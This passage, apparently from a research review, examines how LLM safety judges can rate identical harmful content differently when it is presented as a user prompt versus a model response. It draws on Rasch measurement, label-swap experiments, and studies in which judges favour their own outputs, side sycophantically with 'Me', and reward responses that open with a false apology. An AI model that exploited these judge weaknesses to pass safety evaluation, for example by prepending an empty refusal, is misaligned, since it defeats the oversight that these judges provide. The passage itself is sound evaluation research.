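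One prompt-response pair in the corpus happens to test this. GPT-5.1 answered a sentence about armour-piercing ammunition by repeating it with one extra comma, and the annotators rated both texts level 1 for violence. Drawing any conclusion would take a few hundred such pairs.

### A study that would settle the question

The published data can't separate the effect of a text's role, as prompt or response, from the effects of its length, style and topic, or a judge's bias from the annotators' bias. A new study could separate them by having every judge and every human rater grade the same content both as a user prompt and as a model response.

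The researchers would start with texts that make sense in either role, such as insults, factual statements, stories and instructions, spread evenly across the four harm levels. Each text would appear once as a user's prompt and once as a model's response, with the same wording and amount of context. The researchers would also write each text in two styles, a short statement and a long explanation, and use each style in both roles. This would show whether judges react to the role itself or to the way chatbots usually write.

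The human raters need to be tested the same way as the judges, with some seeing whether a text is a prompt or a response and others seeing only the text. No rater would grade the same text in both roles, because people remember their first grade. But every rater would have to grade some prompts and some responses, because otherwise a difference between raters could be mistaken for a difference between roles. For example, the two people who checked the labels for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* had clearly different thresholds for flagging harm.

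A many-facet model could then estimate the effect of role separately for each judge and for the human raters. If the judges rate a text as less harmful when it is labelled as a response and the raters don't, the judges are biased. If both shift by the same amount, people's idea of harm depends on who is writing, and someone has to decide whether the scale should allow for that. If the label affects neither group but the judges still rate the harm in long explanations too low, the problem is how they handle a style that is common in responses.

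The study should also include real prompts and responses, matched as closely as possible on topic, length and harm level. A threat attributed to a chatbot may be odd enough to affect both human and automated ratings, so results from such texts might not carry over to ordinary conversations.

If a judge flags about half of the texts at a given harm level, about 150 texts in each role would give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.64 logits, the threshold for ETS's class C. Using the same texts in both roles should reduce that number. Microsoft's corpus has enough prompts at every level, but only 100 response decisions at the low level, 39 at medium and 7 at high. Collecting enough human ratings is feasible, since Li and colleagues collected 15,000 by having every participant rate every prompt. They left out responses, partly so that their results wouldn't depend on any particular model.

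## Nine language models rated on a human hate speech scale

Microsoft's annotators gave each text one grade per category of harm, so their data can't show which aspects of harm a judge rates differently from people. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a more detailed survey, in which thousands of people had answered ten questions about hateful comments. They gave the same survey to nine language models and placed the models on the scale derived from the people's answers. This is the most thorough test of measurement invariance for language models that rate harmful text. People wrote all of the comments, so the study can't compare prompts with responses, but its method could be used to do so.

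### Ten questions about each comment

The comments come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labeled by 11,143 people. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built the scale in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. They began with a theory of how hatred escalates, from bias and hostility through dehumanization to violence and genocide, and wrote questions to cover that range. Most questions have five possible answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

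| Question about the comment | Difficulty in people's answers (logits) |
|---|---|
| Is its sentiment negative? | −2.62 |
| Is it disrespectful to the group? | −2.26 |
| Does it attack the group or defend it? | −1.10 |
| Does it insult the group? | −0.94 |
| Does it call the group inferior? | −0.51 |
| Does it dehumanize the group? | 0.61 |
| Does it humiliate the group? | 0.63 |
| Is it hate speech? | 0.86 |
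| Does it call for violence against the group? | 2.22 |
| Does it call for killing large numbers of the group? | 3.11 |

A question's difficulty is roughly how hateful a comment has to be before people choose one of the answers that indicate more hate. The difficulties rise in about the order the theory predicts, which is some evidence that the questions measure one property.

If a judge gives each comment only one score, and its scores are lower than people's, it may have a high threshold for calling anything hateful or a narrow definition of one kind of hatred. With ten answers per comment, a researcher can tell which by comparing each answer with the other nine. If a model answers nine questions much as people do but rarely agrees that a comment calls for violence, the difference is in how it interprets the violence question.

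Each person rated 26 comments, including six from a small reference set that hundreds of others also rated. This overlap lets the Rasch model separate an annotator's strictness from a comment's hatefulness. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes filters for careless or erratic annotators, which left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments.

### Anchoring the models to people's answers

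Sachdeva and Boudol used the many-facet Rasch equation, log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k, where B is the hatefulness of the comment, D the difficulty of the question, C the rater's flagging threshold and F_k the added difficulty of answer k. A model with high "severity" in the paper is therefore less likely to rate a given comment as hateful.

They first fitted the equation to people's answers alone. Then, in a step called anchoring, they kept B and D at those values and let only C and F_k vary to fit the models' answers. Because B is fixed, any bias that all nine models share must appear in their thresholds.

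On 70 reference comments, all nine models flagged hate speech more readily than the median person. Eight models had thresholds between −0.18 logits (GPT-5.4) and −0.76 (GPT-OSS 120B), and Llama 3.3 70B's was below −1. For the same comment and question, GPT-OSS's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's.

In a larger group of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have higher thresholds (r = 0.52). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that more capable models may make finer judgements, but also that developers may have changed how they train models over time.

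### Similar order, different spacing

The researchers also fitted the equation without an anchor, which produced a separate scale from the nine models' answers to 5,990 comments. The comments came out in nearly the same order as on the human scale, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916 (1 would be an identical order).

The spacing of the questions was less similar. The mild questions were spaced roughly the same on both scales, but the severe ones, about dehumanization, violence and genocide, were much further apart on the models' scale. A comment had to be far more extreme for the models than for the human raters before they agreed that it called for mass killing. The hate speech question was easier on the models' scale than on the human scale, and the dehumanization question was harder.

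A difference in units alone doesn't explain this. The models mostly agreed with one another more than people did, and more consistent raters stretch a Rasch scale, but that would have stretched the mild end too.

It is less clear that the models are wrong, because people's answers don't separate the severe levels very well either. Kennedy and colleagues found little difference between the average scores of their violent and genocidal reference comments, and people's answers to the violence and genocide questions correlated at 0.93. The models may be making a distinction that the annotators blurred. Either way, the scale isn't invariant between people and models.

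The correlation of 0.916 probably also overstates how well a single judge would rank ordinary texts. It is based on the combined answers of nine models to ten questions, and Kennedy and colleagues deliberately selected many very hateful and very supportive comments, which are easy to rank.

### Order and level in two other studies

Judges can rank texts about equally well and still give them very different scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, preregistered hypotheses and then had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average grades ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it.

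A judge's strictness also depended on what it was grading. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge of the Brazilian essays. On English essays, it graded below the human raters by 19% of the score range, which put it in the middle of the group. The two sets of essays differ in language, rubric and scale, so we can't tell which difference caused the change. But correcting Llama's English grades for the leniency it showed on the Brazilian essays would have made them worse. A correction that developers measure on prompts could fail on responses in the same way.

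The size of the error can vary with quality too. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human grade for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. Some of this is regression to the mean, because the essays with the lowest human grades include some that people graded too harshly. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli used the English essays, which had two human graders. He sorted the essays by the first grader's scores and compared the judges with the second grader. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but the effect disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth.

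In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers who rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. Every configuration ranked pairs of answers as the workers did more often than chance (50%), but the best was only 66% accurate. The workers rated 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges rated between 3.0% and 97.9% of the same answers acceptable, depending on the configuration. Two configurations with almost identical accuracy on pairs had average scores 4.4 points apart on a nine-point scale.

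Only one worker rated each answer. Random errors in those ratings would make the judges look worse at ordering answers, but they would mostly cancel out in the averages, so they can't explain such large gaps in acceptance.

Lyu and Thompson point out that shifting or stretching the scores within a task changes their average without changing their order. Likewise, a judge could rank prompts correctly among themselves, and responses among themselves, and still grade every response one level too low. Rank correlations calculated separately for prompts and responses can't detect this.

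### Differences between questions

To find which questions accounted for the models' differences from people, Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question. Each term measures how far the model's threshold for that question differs from its overall threshold. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant, while chance would produce about nine at the loosest level they marked (p < 0.1).

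All nine models were more likely to answer "yes" to the hate speech question than their other answers would predict. They were generally less likely than predicted to answer "yes" on dehumanization, violence and genocide. These predictions account for each model's own overall threshold, which was low, so a model that fell below its prediction was not always less likely than people to answer "yes".

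One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people considered it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. Another comment was about violence against disabled people. Around 88% of both people and models agreed it was violent, but 75% of people called it genocidal and only one of the nine models did.

Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do, but call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near the name of a group. They suspect that safety training causes the second tendency. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they chose their examples because the disagreements were large.

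The same model could therefore seem too strict to a developer who asks it only for a hate speech label and too lenient to one who asks only about dehumanization. If prompts and responses tend to contain different kinds of content, perhaps more insults in prompts and more descriptions of violence in responses, that alone could make a judge's overall scores differ between the two.

### Answers that don't form a scale

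As comments become more hateful, the most likely answer to a question should move up one option at a time. It does so if the values of F_k rise from each step to the next, because each value marks the point where an answer becomes as likely as the one below it. When the values don't rise, the answer options are "disordered".

One example is a three-answer question about a comment exactly in the middle of the scale, so that B − D − C is 0.

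| Values of F_k | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 (ordered) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1, then −1 (disordered) | 42% | 16% | 42% |

In the disordered case, raters mostly skip the middle answer, "Neither", even for a comment that belongs there. It isn't the most likely answer for any comment, so it isn't much use as a level between the other two.

Sachdeva and Boudol checked this for the nine models using the original answer options, and also calculated how well the models agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha). Some of their results follow.

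| Question | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Models' answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | Ordered |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 | One step disordered |
| Status (inferior or superior) | 0.54 | 0.73 | One step disordered |
| Dehumanization | 0.55 | 0.72 | No overall order |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | No overall order |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | No overall order |

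On violence, the models agreed with one another more than people did, even though the five answer options didn't work as a scale for them. For example, if all nine models switched from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at the same point, they would agree perfectly, but the three options in between would be useless.

Human annotators had trouble with these options too. Kennedy and colleagues merged answers that annotators couldn't use consistently, and the final human scale has two answers for status, dehumanization, violence and genocide, and three for humiliation. The models used all five humiliation answers in order, so the number of levels that works for people may not be right for a language model.

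The same check would be useful for a safety judge that grades harm from 0 to 3. If the judge rarely uses level 1 for texts that belong there, a filter that blocks level 2 and above will block nearly the same texts as one that blocks level 1 and above. The check should cover prompts and responses separately, since a judge might use all four levels for one and only two for the other.

### The order of the questions

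Sachdeva and Boudol also gave the models a version of the survey that began with the question about genocide and put the milder questions later. Most models became less likely to give hateful answers. The change was significant for four of them, the four lowest on the capability index. Their odds of giving the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of between 1.31 (MiniMax M2.5) and 1.84 (GPT-OSS 120B).

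A factor of 1.84 is 0.61 logits, just below 0.64, where ETS's class C begins. The new version also left out an example from the dehumanization question, so question order may not account for all of the change. Either way, a researcher who compares prompts with responses should use identical questions in the same order for both.

### Comments about different groups

In the test closest to a comparison of user prompts and model responses, the researchers estimated how much each model's threshold shifted for comments targeting each of 14 groups, such as women, Muslims and gay people. Of the 126 estimated shifts, 82 were significant.

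All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scores predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models mostly flagged less readily than predicted, while the less capable ones flagged more readily.

The count of 82 may be too high. The tests treat a model's ten answers about a comment as independent, but the model gave all ten at once, and its overall judgment of the comment could have influenced each one. Sunkavalli found this effect in essay marking, where a judge's marks on different criteria had a median correlation of 0.31 after accounting for essay quality. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the judge marked each criterion in a separate call.

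The anchor is also a problem, because people's ratings depend on the target group too. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used the same corpus in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* to compare how people rated comments about Black and white targets. For equally hateful comments, the typical Black annotator's odds of giving a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the typical white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were also more likely to give hateful ratings to comments about their own groups.

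If few of the people who rated comments about Muslims were Muslim, the human scores for those comments could be too low, and nine accurate models would all seem too ready to flag them. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling the differences between annotators "bias" because there is no agreed correct rating to compare them with. Agreement statistics didn't reveal these differences, because Black annotators agreed among themselves about as well as white annotators did.

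### Replacing the target group with the text's role

Sachdeva and Boudol's adjustment for target groups enters the Rasch equation in the same way as G, the term for a judge's bias towards one text role. Researchers could therefore test for role bias by replacing the target group with the role. If a judge's G is −0.3 for prompts and +0.3 for responses, its odds of giving the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as high for a prompt as for an equally hateful response. Adding a term for each combination of question and role could show whether this gap comes from all ten questions or only one or two.

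Collecting the human ratings would be harder than the statistical analysis. The test needs prompts and responses that people have already placed on one scale, so annotators would have to answer the same questions about both. As in Kennedy and colleagues' design, every annotator could rate a few texts from a shared reference set. Including both prompts and responses in that set would link the two roles.

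The prompts and responses should also cover a similar range of hatefulness. This version of the Rasch model assumes that a judge's scores rise equally steeply with harm for every kind of text. A judge might overrate all mild texts and underrate all severe ones, as some of Sunkavalli's judges did with essays. If most of the responses were mild, this judge would seem biased against responses, even though it treats both roles alike.

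The number of texts is manageable, since the smallest target group in Sachdeva and Boudol's analysis seems to have had only about 530 answers per model, or 53 comments with ten questions each. Larger samples would be better, especially if answers about the same text aren't independent.

Microsoft's 1,250 pairs don't meet these requirements because their four grades are for different kinds of harm and can't serve as four questions about one kind. The hate speech corpus has suitable questions, but its texts are social media comments of at most 600 characters, much shorter than the typical response in Microsoft's study.

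Researchers could run part of the test without new human ratings by showing a judge each of the 70 reference comments twice, labeled once as a user's message and once as a chatbot's reply. Any consistent change in the judge's threshold would come from the label.

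## Experiments that change a text's label or style but not its harm

Matching prompts and responses on harm is difficult, but researchers can avoid the problem by having a judge score the same text twice and changing only the stated author. Differences in content then can't explain a change in the score, and neither can mistakes in human harm labels, because the comparison doesn't need them. If researchers repeat each judgment to average out random variation between runs, any remaining change must come from the stated author.

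The method is most convincing for qualities that don't depend on the author, such as the feasibility of a research plan. Harm is less clear-cut, since "I know where you live" is more threatening from a chatbot than from a user typing to one. A judge that rates the chatbot's message as more harmful may well be right, so human raters have to see the labels too.

### Telling the judge who wrote a text

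Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten language models pick 20 plot elements for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Because every model chose from the same sentences, writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, without being told the source.

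In the main experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had rated almost equally. The judge then rated both selections under each of two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the "your own selection" label. The true author made no significant difference (0.02 points), though that result was likely because the paired selections had been chosen for their similar scores.

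Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Only the increase was reliable for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only the decrease was reliable for GPT-5.5. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after one model had rewritten them all in the same style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. True authorship again had no significant effect. Whether the label raises or lowers a score therefore depends on what the judge is asked to rate.

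A label can change a judge's score even when it is only part of a filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three models score the writing in four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10. Each text appeared under six filenames, including "Document", "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT", and each model scored each text 152 times under each filename. Compared with filenames that included Popov's first name or no name, those that named an AI product lowered the average score by 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

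Some individual texts showed larger effects than these small averages. Changing the label on a book segment moved Sonnet's average score by as much as 0.85 points, almost half the gap between its highest-rated and lowest-rated texts. Sonnet scored that segment 0.56 points lower under its own brand's label than under rival brands' labels, but it scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own brand's label.

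Four texts is a small sample, so Popov ran a second study with 90 AI-written texts. This time all three judges scored texts with AI names lower than texts with human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. Popov also estimated how much of the variation due to labels was the same for every text. It was just over 60% for Sol and Argon but only 18% for Sonnet. If a safety judge reacted to the label "assistant" as Sonnet reacts to filenames, the average change over a thousand texts could be close to zero even though a filter's decisions changed on many of them.

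The way the label reaches the judge also seems to matter. Popov sent the filenames as text inside the prompt. In a small check of this method on the exam answer, the filename containing "Claude" raised the average mark Claude gave from 3.56 to 4.25. When Claude opened an uploaded file instead, the same filename lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49.

A third experiment reports much larger effects but is less reliable. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open-weight models to choose the better of two summaries. The same language model had written both, but the researchers labelled one "LLM" and the other as the product of an older, extractive method. When the models gave a direct verdict, they chose the summary labelled "LLM" 29 to 51 percentage points more often than they did without labels.

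A label effect should reverse when the labels are swapped, but the paper's results on this conflict. One set of counts shows the judges still mostly choosing the first summary, while another shows them moving towards the second. This makes it hard to know how much of the original shift came from the label.

### Telling the judge who is speaking

The experiment closest to safety judging, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, tests how models assign blame in discussions between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. Farzi, Dietz and Carton replaced one editor's username with "Me", left every message unchanged, and asked four models three questions. The table shows how often the models recognised the attack or named the attacker.

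| Question | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conversation end in a personal attack? | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Who made the attack? | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

Calling the attacker "Me" cut the blame on that person by about eight points, or about ten when the researchers removed the attack and left only the messages before it. With the attack visible, the drop was 2 points for GPT-4.1-mini but 20 for Llama 3.1 8B.

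The apparent improvement when someone else is "Me" probably doesn't reflect better judgment, because in a two-person conversation a model that avoids blaming "Me" can only choose the attacker. When the researchers checked this for the second question, the gain was 13 points with two speakers and disappeared with six.

The first question is closest to a safety judge's task, because it is about whether harmful content is present, not who is responsible for it. Answers to it barely changed on average, which suggests that a rubric about content may be less sensitive to a speaker's label than one about fault or intent. But every conversation in the study contained an attack, so the result only covers missed attacks. A label could still change how often a judge raises a false alarm.

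### How far these results carry over to harm

None of these four experiments tests a safety judge on the same text presented once as a user's message and once as an assistant's reply. Their results also don't agree well enough to predict the result of such a test.

The directions differ partly because the labels refer to different parties. "Your own selection" refers to the judge. "ChatGPT" in a filename refers to a product that may or may not be the judge, and the product's reputation may also affect the judgment. "Me" presumably refers to the person asking the question, and Farzi and colleagues relate its effect to sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with their users.

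The label "assistant" could affect a judge in more than one of these ways. A judge that is itself an AI assistant might treat the reply as its own work and be lenient, as most judges in Chae and colleagues' study were. It might instead be stricter because the author is an AI, as Popov's judges were with AI-written texts. The label "user" might give a text some of the protection that "Me" does, although the user in a safety judge's input is usually not the person instructing the judge.

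The effect sizes are easier to compare. An effect of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, which would be 0.2 levels on a harm scale from 0 to 3. Popov's average effects of 0.1 to 0.2 points would be 0.03 to 0.06 levels. A judge that gives only whole levels could produce an average shift of 0.2 by moving one text in five by a full level.

On the low-level texts in Microsoft's data, GPT-5's flag rate was at least 30 points lower for responses than for prompts. If the label changed one in five low-level responses from flagged (1) to not flagged (0), it could account for a good part of that gap. An effect the size of Popov's averages could account for very little of it. Neither study measured harm, so this comparison shows only how large a label effect would have to be to matter.

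The experiments give some guidance for testing a safety judge directly. The test needs many texts, because the effect may differ between them. It also needs a version with no label, because otherwise researchers can't tell leniency towards responses from strictness towards prompts. It should present each text's role, user or model, exactly as the working system does.

### Apologies and empty agreement

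A judge that ignores the role label can still treat prompts and responses differently if it reacts to phrases that occur mainly in one of them. For example, models sometimes begin a response by apologising that they can't help, but users rarely begin a prompt that way.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how such phrases affect safety judgments. They collected responses to 576 prompts in five areas: misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. Eleven models from 2023 and 2024 judged pairs of responses, choosing the safer one or calling a tie.

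In the first test, the two responses were the same text, except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was always a tie. For example, both responses in one pair gave ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory, but the apologetic version first said that the chatbot could not respond. The first column of figures is the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the apologetic version, minus the percentage in which it preferred the original.

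| Judge | Net preference for the apology | Change in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The last column comes from a more realistic test. The researchers compared responses from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's responses, and measured how many percentage points more often that model won. The effect is much smaller, presumably because most of these pairs differ in other ways and the apology decides only the close ones. Still, with five of the judges, a model could gain 10 points or more by adding a false refusal to otherwise unchanged responses.

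When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword responses to be longer with the same meaning, win rates changed by less than 2.5 points. In the test with near-identical pairs, most judges that reacted to length preferred the shorter version. This is some evidence against the idea that judges rate responses as safer just because they are long, although the experiment lengthened existing responses and did not test short prompts expanded to a page.

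The researchers also tried panels of judges that decide by majority vote. The best panel combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because some of their biases were in opposite directions. It was more robust than most single judges but still reacted to apologies, which is unsurprising because two of its three members strongly preferred the apologetic version on their own. Voting cancels biases that differ between judges, but nine of the eleven judges shared the bias toward apologies.

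These judges compared responses and did not grade harm, so the figures can't be converted into harm levels. Apologies can't explain much of the gap in Microsoft's study, because only 19 of the 1,250 responses opened with a stock refusal.

Agreeing to a request has the opposite effect. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of harmful requests, each with four harmful responses and eight harmless ones. One of the harmless responses promises to help and then stops, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide to stealing your neighbors puppy" with no guide after it. The researchers count it as harmless because it gives a thief nothing to use.

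GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave these empty promises an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, although its instructions explicitly required it to count an affirmative answer without harmful content as safe. For the request about the puppy, it gave the empty promise a 1 in all three runs, while a response that listed actual methods of stealing pets in the tone of an academic study averaged 0.667.

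Yang and colleagues found a related problem in several guard models, which often passed harmful answers that presented the content as an example of what not to do. Llama Guard gave such answers an average score of 0.082, nearly the same as for completely safe ones. Most of the harmful responses that GPT-5 missed in Microsoft's study had a similar explanatory framing. But Yang and colleagues didn't compare the same answer with and without the framing, so the framing may not be the whole cause.

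Apologies in a response lower a judge's harm score and empty promises raise it, so the net bias depends on which chatbot wrote the responses. A chatbot that often apologises would get scores that are too low, while one that agrees to help and then gives vague answers would get scores that are too high. If a company replaced its chatbot, the gap between prompt and response scores could change even though the judge stayed the same.

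### The word "you"

The most detailed study of a single stylistic feature, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), is about online comments rather than chatbots. It compared language models with crowd workers who had labelled 1.25 million comments on news articles. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic.

Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" or related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. An individual human rater, compared with the majority of the other raters, wrongly flagged 6% and 10% of these comments, respectively. When Yue and Vance set seven language models to flag as many comments as the crowd did, each model flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none.

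Commenters address someone more often in replies. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that started a thread contained "you" or a related word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. As a result, Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12. A researcher using Haiku's labels would have concluded that discussions become more toxic as they go on, which the crowd's labels do not support.

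To test whether the word "you" itself was responsible, Yue and Vance used a fixed rule to change it to "they" or "them" in 24,116 comments, leaving the rest of the wording alone. Haiku classified "Dude, are you stalking him? Kinda creepy" as toxic, but classified it as not toxic when "you" became "they". Across the sample, the rewriting removed 67% of the false rise. Changing "they" to "you" in clearly non-toxic replies raised Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

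Haiku's extra flags were just as strongly tied to the word "you" among comments that no crowd rater had found toxic or insulting, even though the raters read the original versions, with "you" in them. Raters who could see which comment a reply was answering did not report a rise either. The rewriting may still have reduced the real harm of some comments, because an insult can be worse when it is addressed to its target.

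Telling Haiku in its prompt that addressing someone is not by itself toxic was meant to correct the false rise but increased it. Adding eight labelled examples also increased it, although they slightly improved Haiku's overall agreement with the crowd (kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.27). In general, overall agreement was a poor guide to how much a model distorted the trend. At equal flag rates, the two Claude models agreed with the crowd best of the seven and distorted the trend most.

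The word "you" may not matter much for chatbots. In a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, it did not raise Haiku's rate of false flags (a difference of −0.2 points), although Haiku flagged turns with three or more such words more often than turns with none. Most safe turns in that collection address the other party anyway. The study is more useful here as a fully measured example of how a feature creates a bias between two groups of texts.

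### How a style becomes a role bias

In an invented example, a judge sees only the text, not whether it is a prompt or a response. At harm level 2, it flags 70% of plainly worded texts but only 40% of texts worded as explanations. Of the prompts, 10% are worded as explanations, compared with 80% of the responses.

| At harm level 2 | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share worded as an explanation | 10% | 80% |
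| Flag rate, plain texts | 70% | 70% |
| Flag rate, explanations | 40% | 40% |
| Flag rate, all texts | 67% | 46% |

The judge treats explanations the same way in both roles, yet it flags equally harmful responses 21 points less often than prompts. That meets the definition of differential item functioning (DIF). The size of the gap follows from a simple product:

gap in flag rates = difference in how common the feature is × effect of the feature

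Here the role bias from the feature is 0.7 × (−30) = −21 points. A feature that strongly affects the judge creates no role bias if it is equally common in prompts and responses, while a feature with a weak effect can create a noticeable bias if nearly all responses have it and hardly any prompts do. Removing the words "user" and "assistant" from the judge's input would not change this bias.

Yue and Vance's figures fit this formula quite well. Haiku flagged non-toxic comments containing "you" or a related word 16.9 points more often than those without. The share with such a word rises from 23% to 61% deep in a thread, so the formula predicts about 6 extra points of false flags there. The measured rise was about one point per level, or about 6 points over six levels.

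A researcher with enough data can check for a linked feature by adding it to the DIF test. In the invented example, the role term in a logistic regression would fall to zero once the regression also included a term for explanations. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's false flags no longer rose with depth.

Such an adjustment can overstate the feature's effect. Holding the number of second-person words constant removed all of Haiku's false rise, but rewriting those words removed only two-thirds of it. The remaining third presumably comes from things that tend to accompany "you", such as disagreeing with the person addressed. Measuring how much of a judge's error a feature causes therefore requires editing the text, because the adjustment shows only that the feature is associated with the error.

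Adjustment also fails when a feature is nearly absent from one role, as it does for length in Microsoft's data. Opening refusals and promises to help probably have this problem, so testing them requires edits like those of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant. A researcher can add or delete an apology without changing the rest of a response. Explanatory framing is much harder to isolate, because rewriting an explanation as a bare instruction may also make it more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Human raters would have to grade both versions before a researcher could treat a difference in the judge's scores as an error.

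## Experiments that reword the safety policy

A judge's instructions can also differ between prompts and responses. Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma, a 2024 guard model, lists the same kinds of harm for both but words the rules differently. A prompt "shall not contain or seek generation of" the forbidden content, while a chatbot "shall not generate" it. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has a jailbreak category for prompts only. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics that grade a prompt by the harm it is likely to lead to and a response by the harm it contains. The instructions in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), like Llama Guard's, differ only in the words "User" and "Agent".

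If a system with separate instructions for prompts and responses gives responses lower scores, the difference in wording may be the reason. Hu and colleagues used one rubric for both, so wording differences can't explain the gap in Microsoft's data. But they could produce a similar gap elsewhere, and several experiments show how large the effect of wording can be.

### Equivalent policies, different verdicts

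In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested safety judges on the same 500 records of AI agents' inputs and actions, changing only the policy. Under the basic policy, a record was unsafe if the agent did any of six things, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorization.

A language model rewrote this policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning. It changed the syntax (for example, from active to passive), replaced words with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators then compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default verdict in case of doubt, and how serious a risk must be. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six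 points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the model redid the others until they passed.

Two other policies, one strict and one lenient, cover the same six things. Under the strict one, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it is unsafe only if the user clearly didn't authorize the recipient or if the disclosure causes significant harm. A good judge should ignore the equivalent rewrites and respond to the change in strictness.

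Language models can give different verdicts on the same record under the same policy. Weng and colleagues therefore ran the basic policy three times on every record, at the temperature setting that makes output most repeatable, and counted how often two runs disagreed. They subtracted this disagreement rate from the share of verdicts that flipped between safe and unsafe under each rewrite. The last column of the table gives the flips between the strict and lenient policies without this subtraction.

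| Judge | Random variation | Syntax | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All equivalent rewrites | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

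GPT-5.4-mini flips 7% to 9% of its verdicts under each rewrite, but nearly all of those flips are random, so it would look rather unstable without the subtraction. The subtraction may even be slightly too large, because the researchers compare each rewrite with the majority verdict of the three runs, which is steadier than a single run. A judge unaffected by rewording could therefore score a little below zero.

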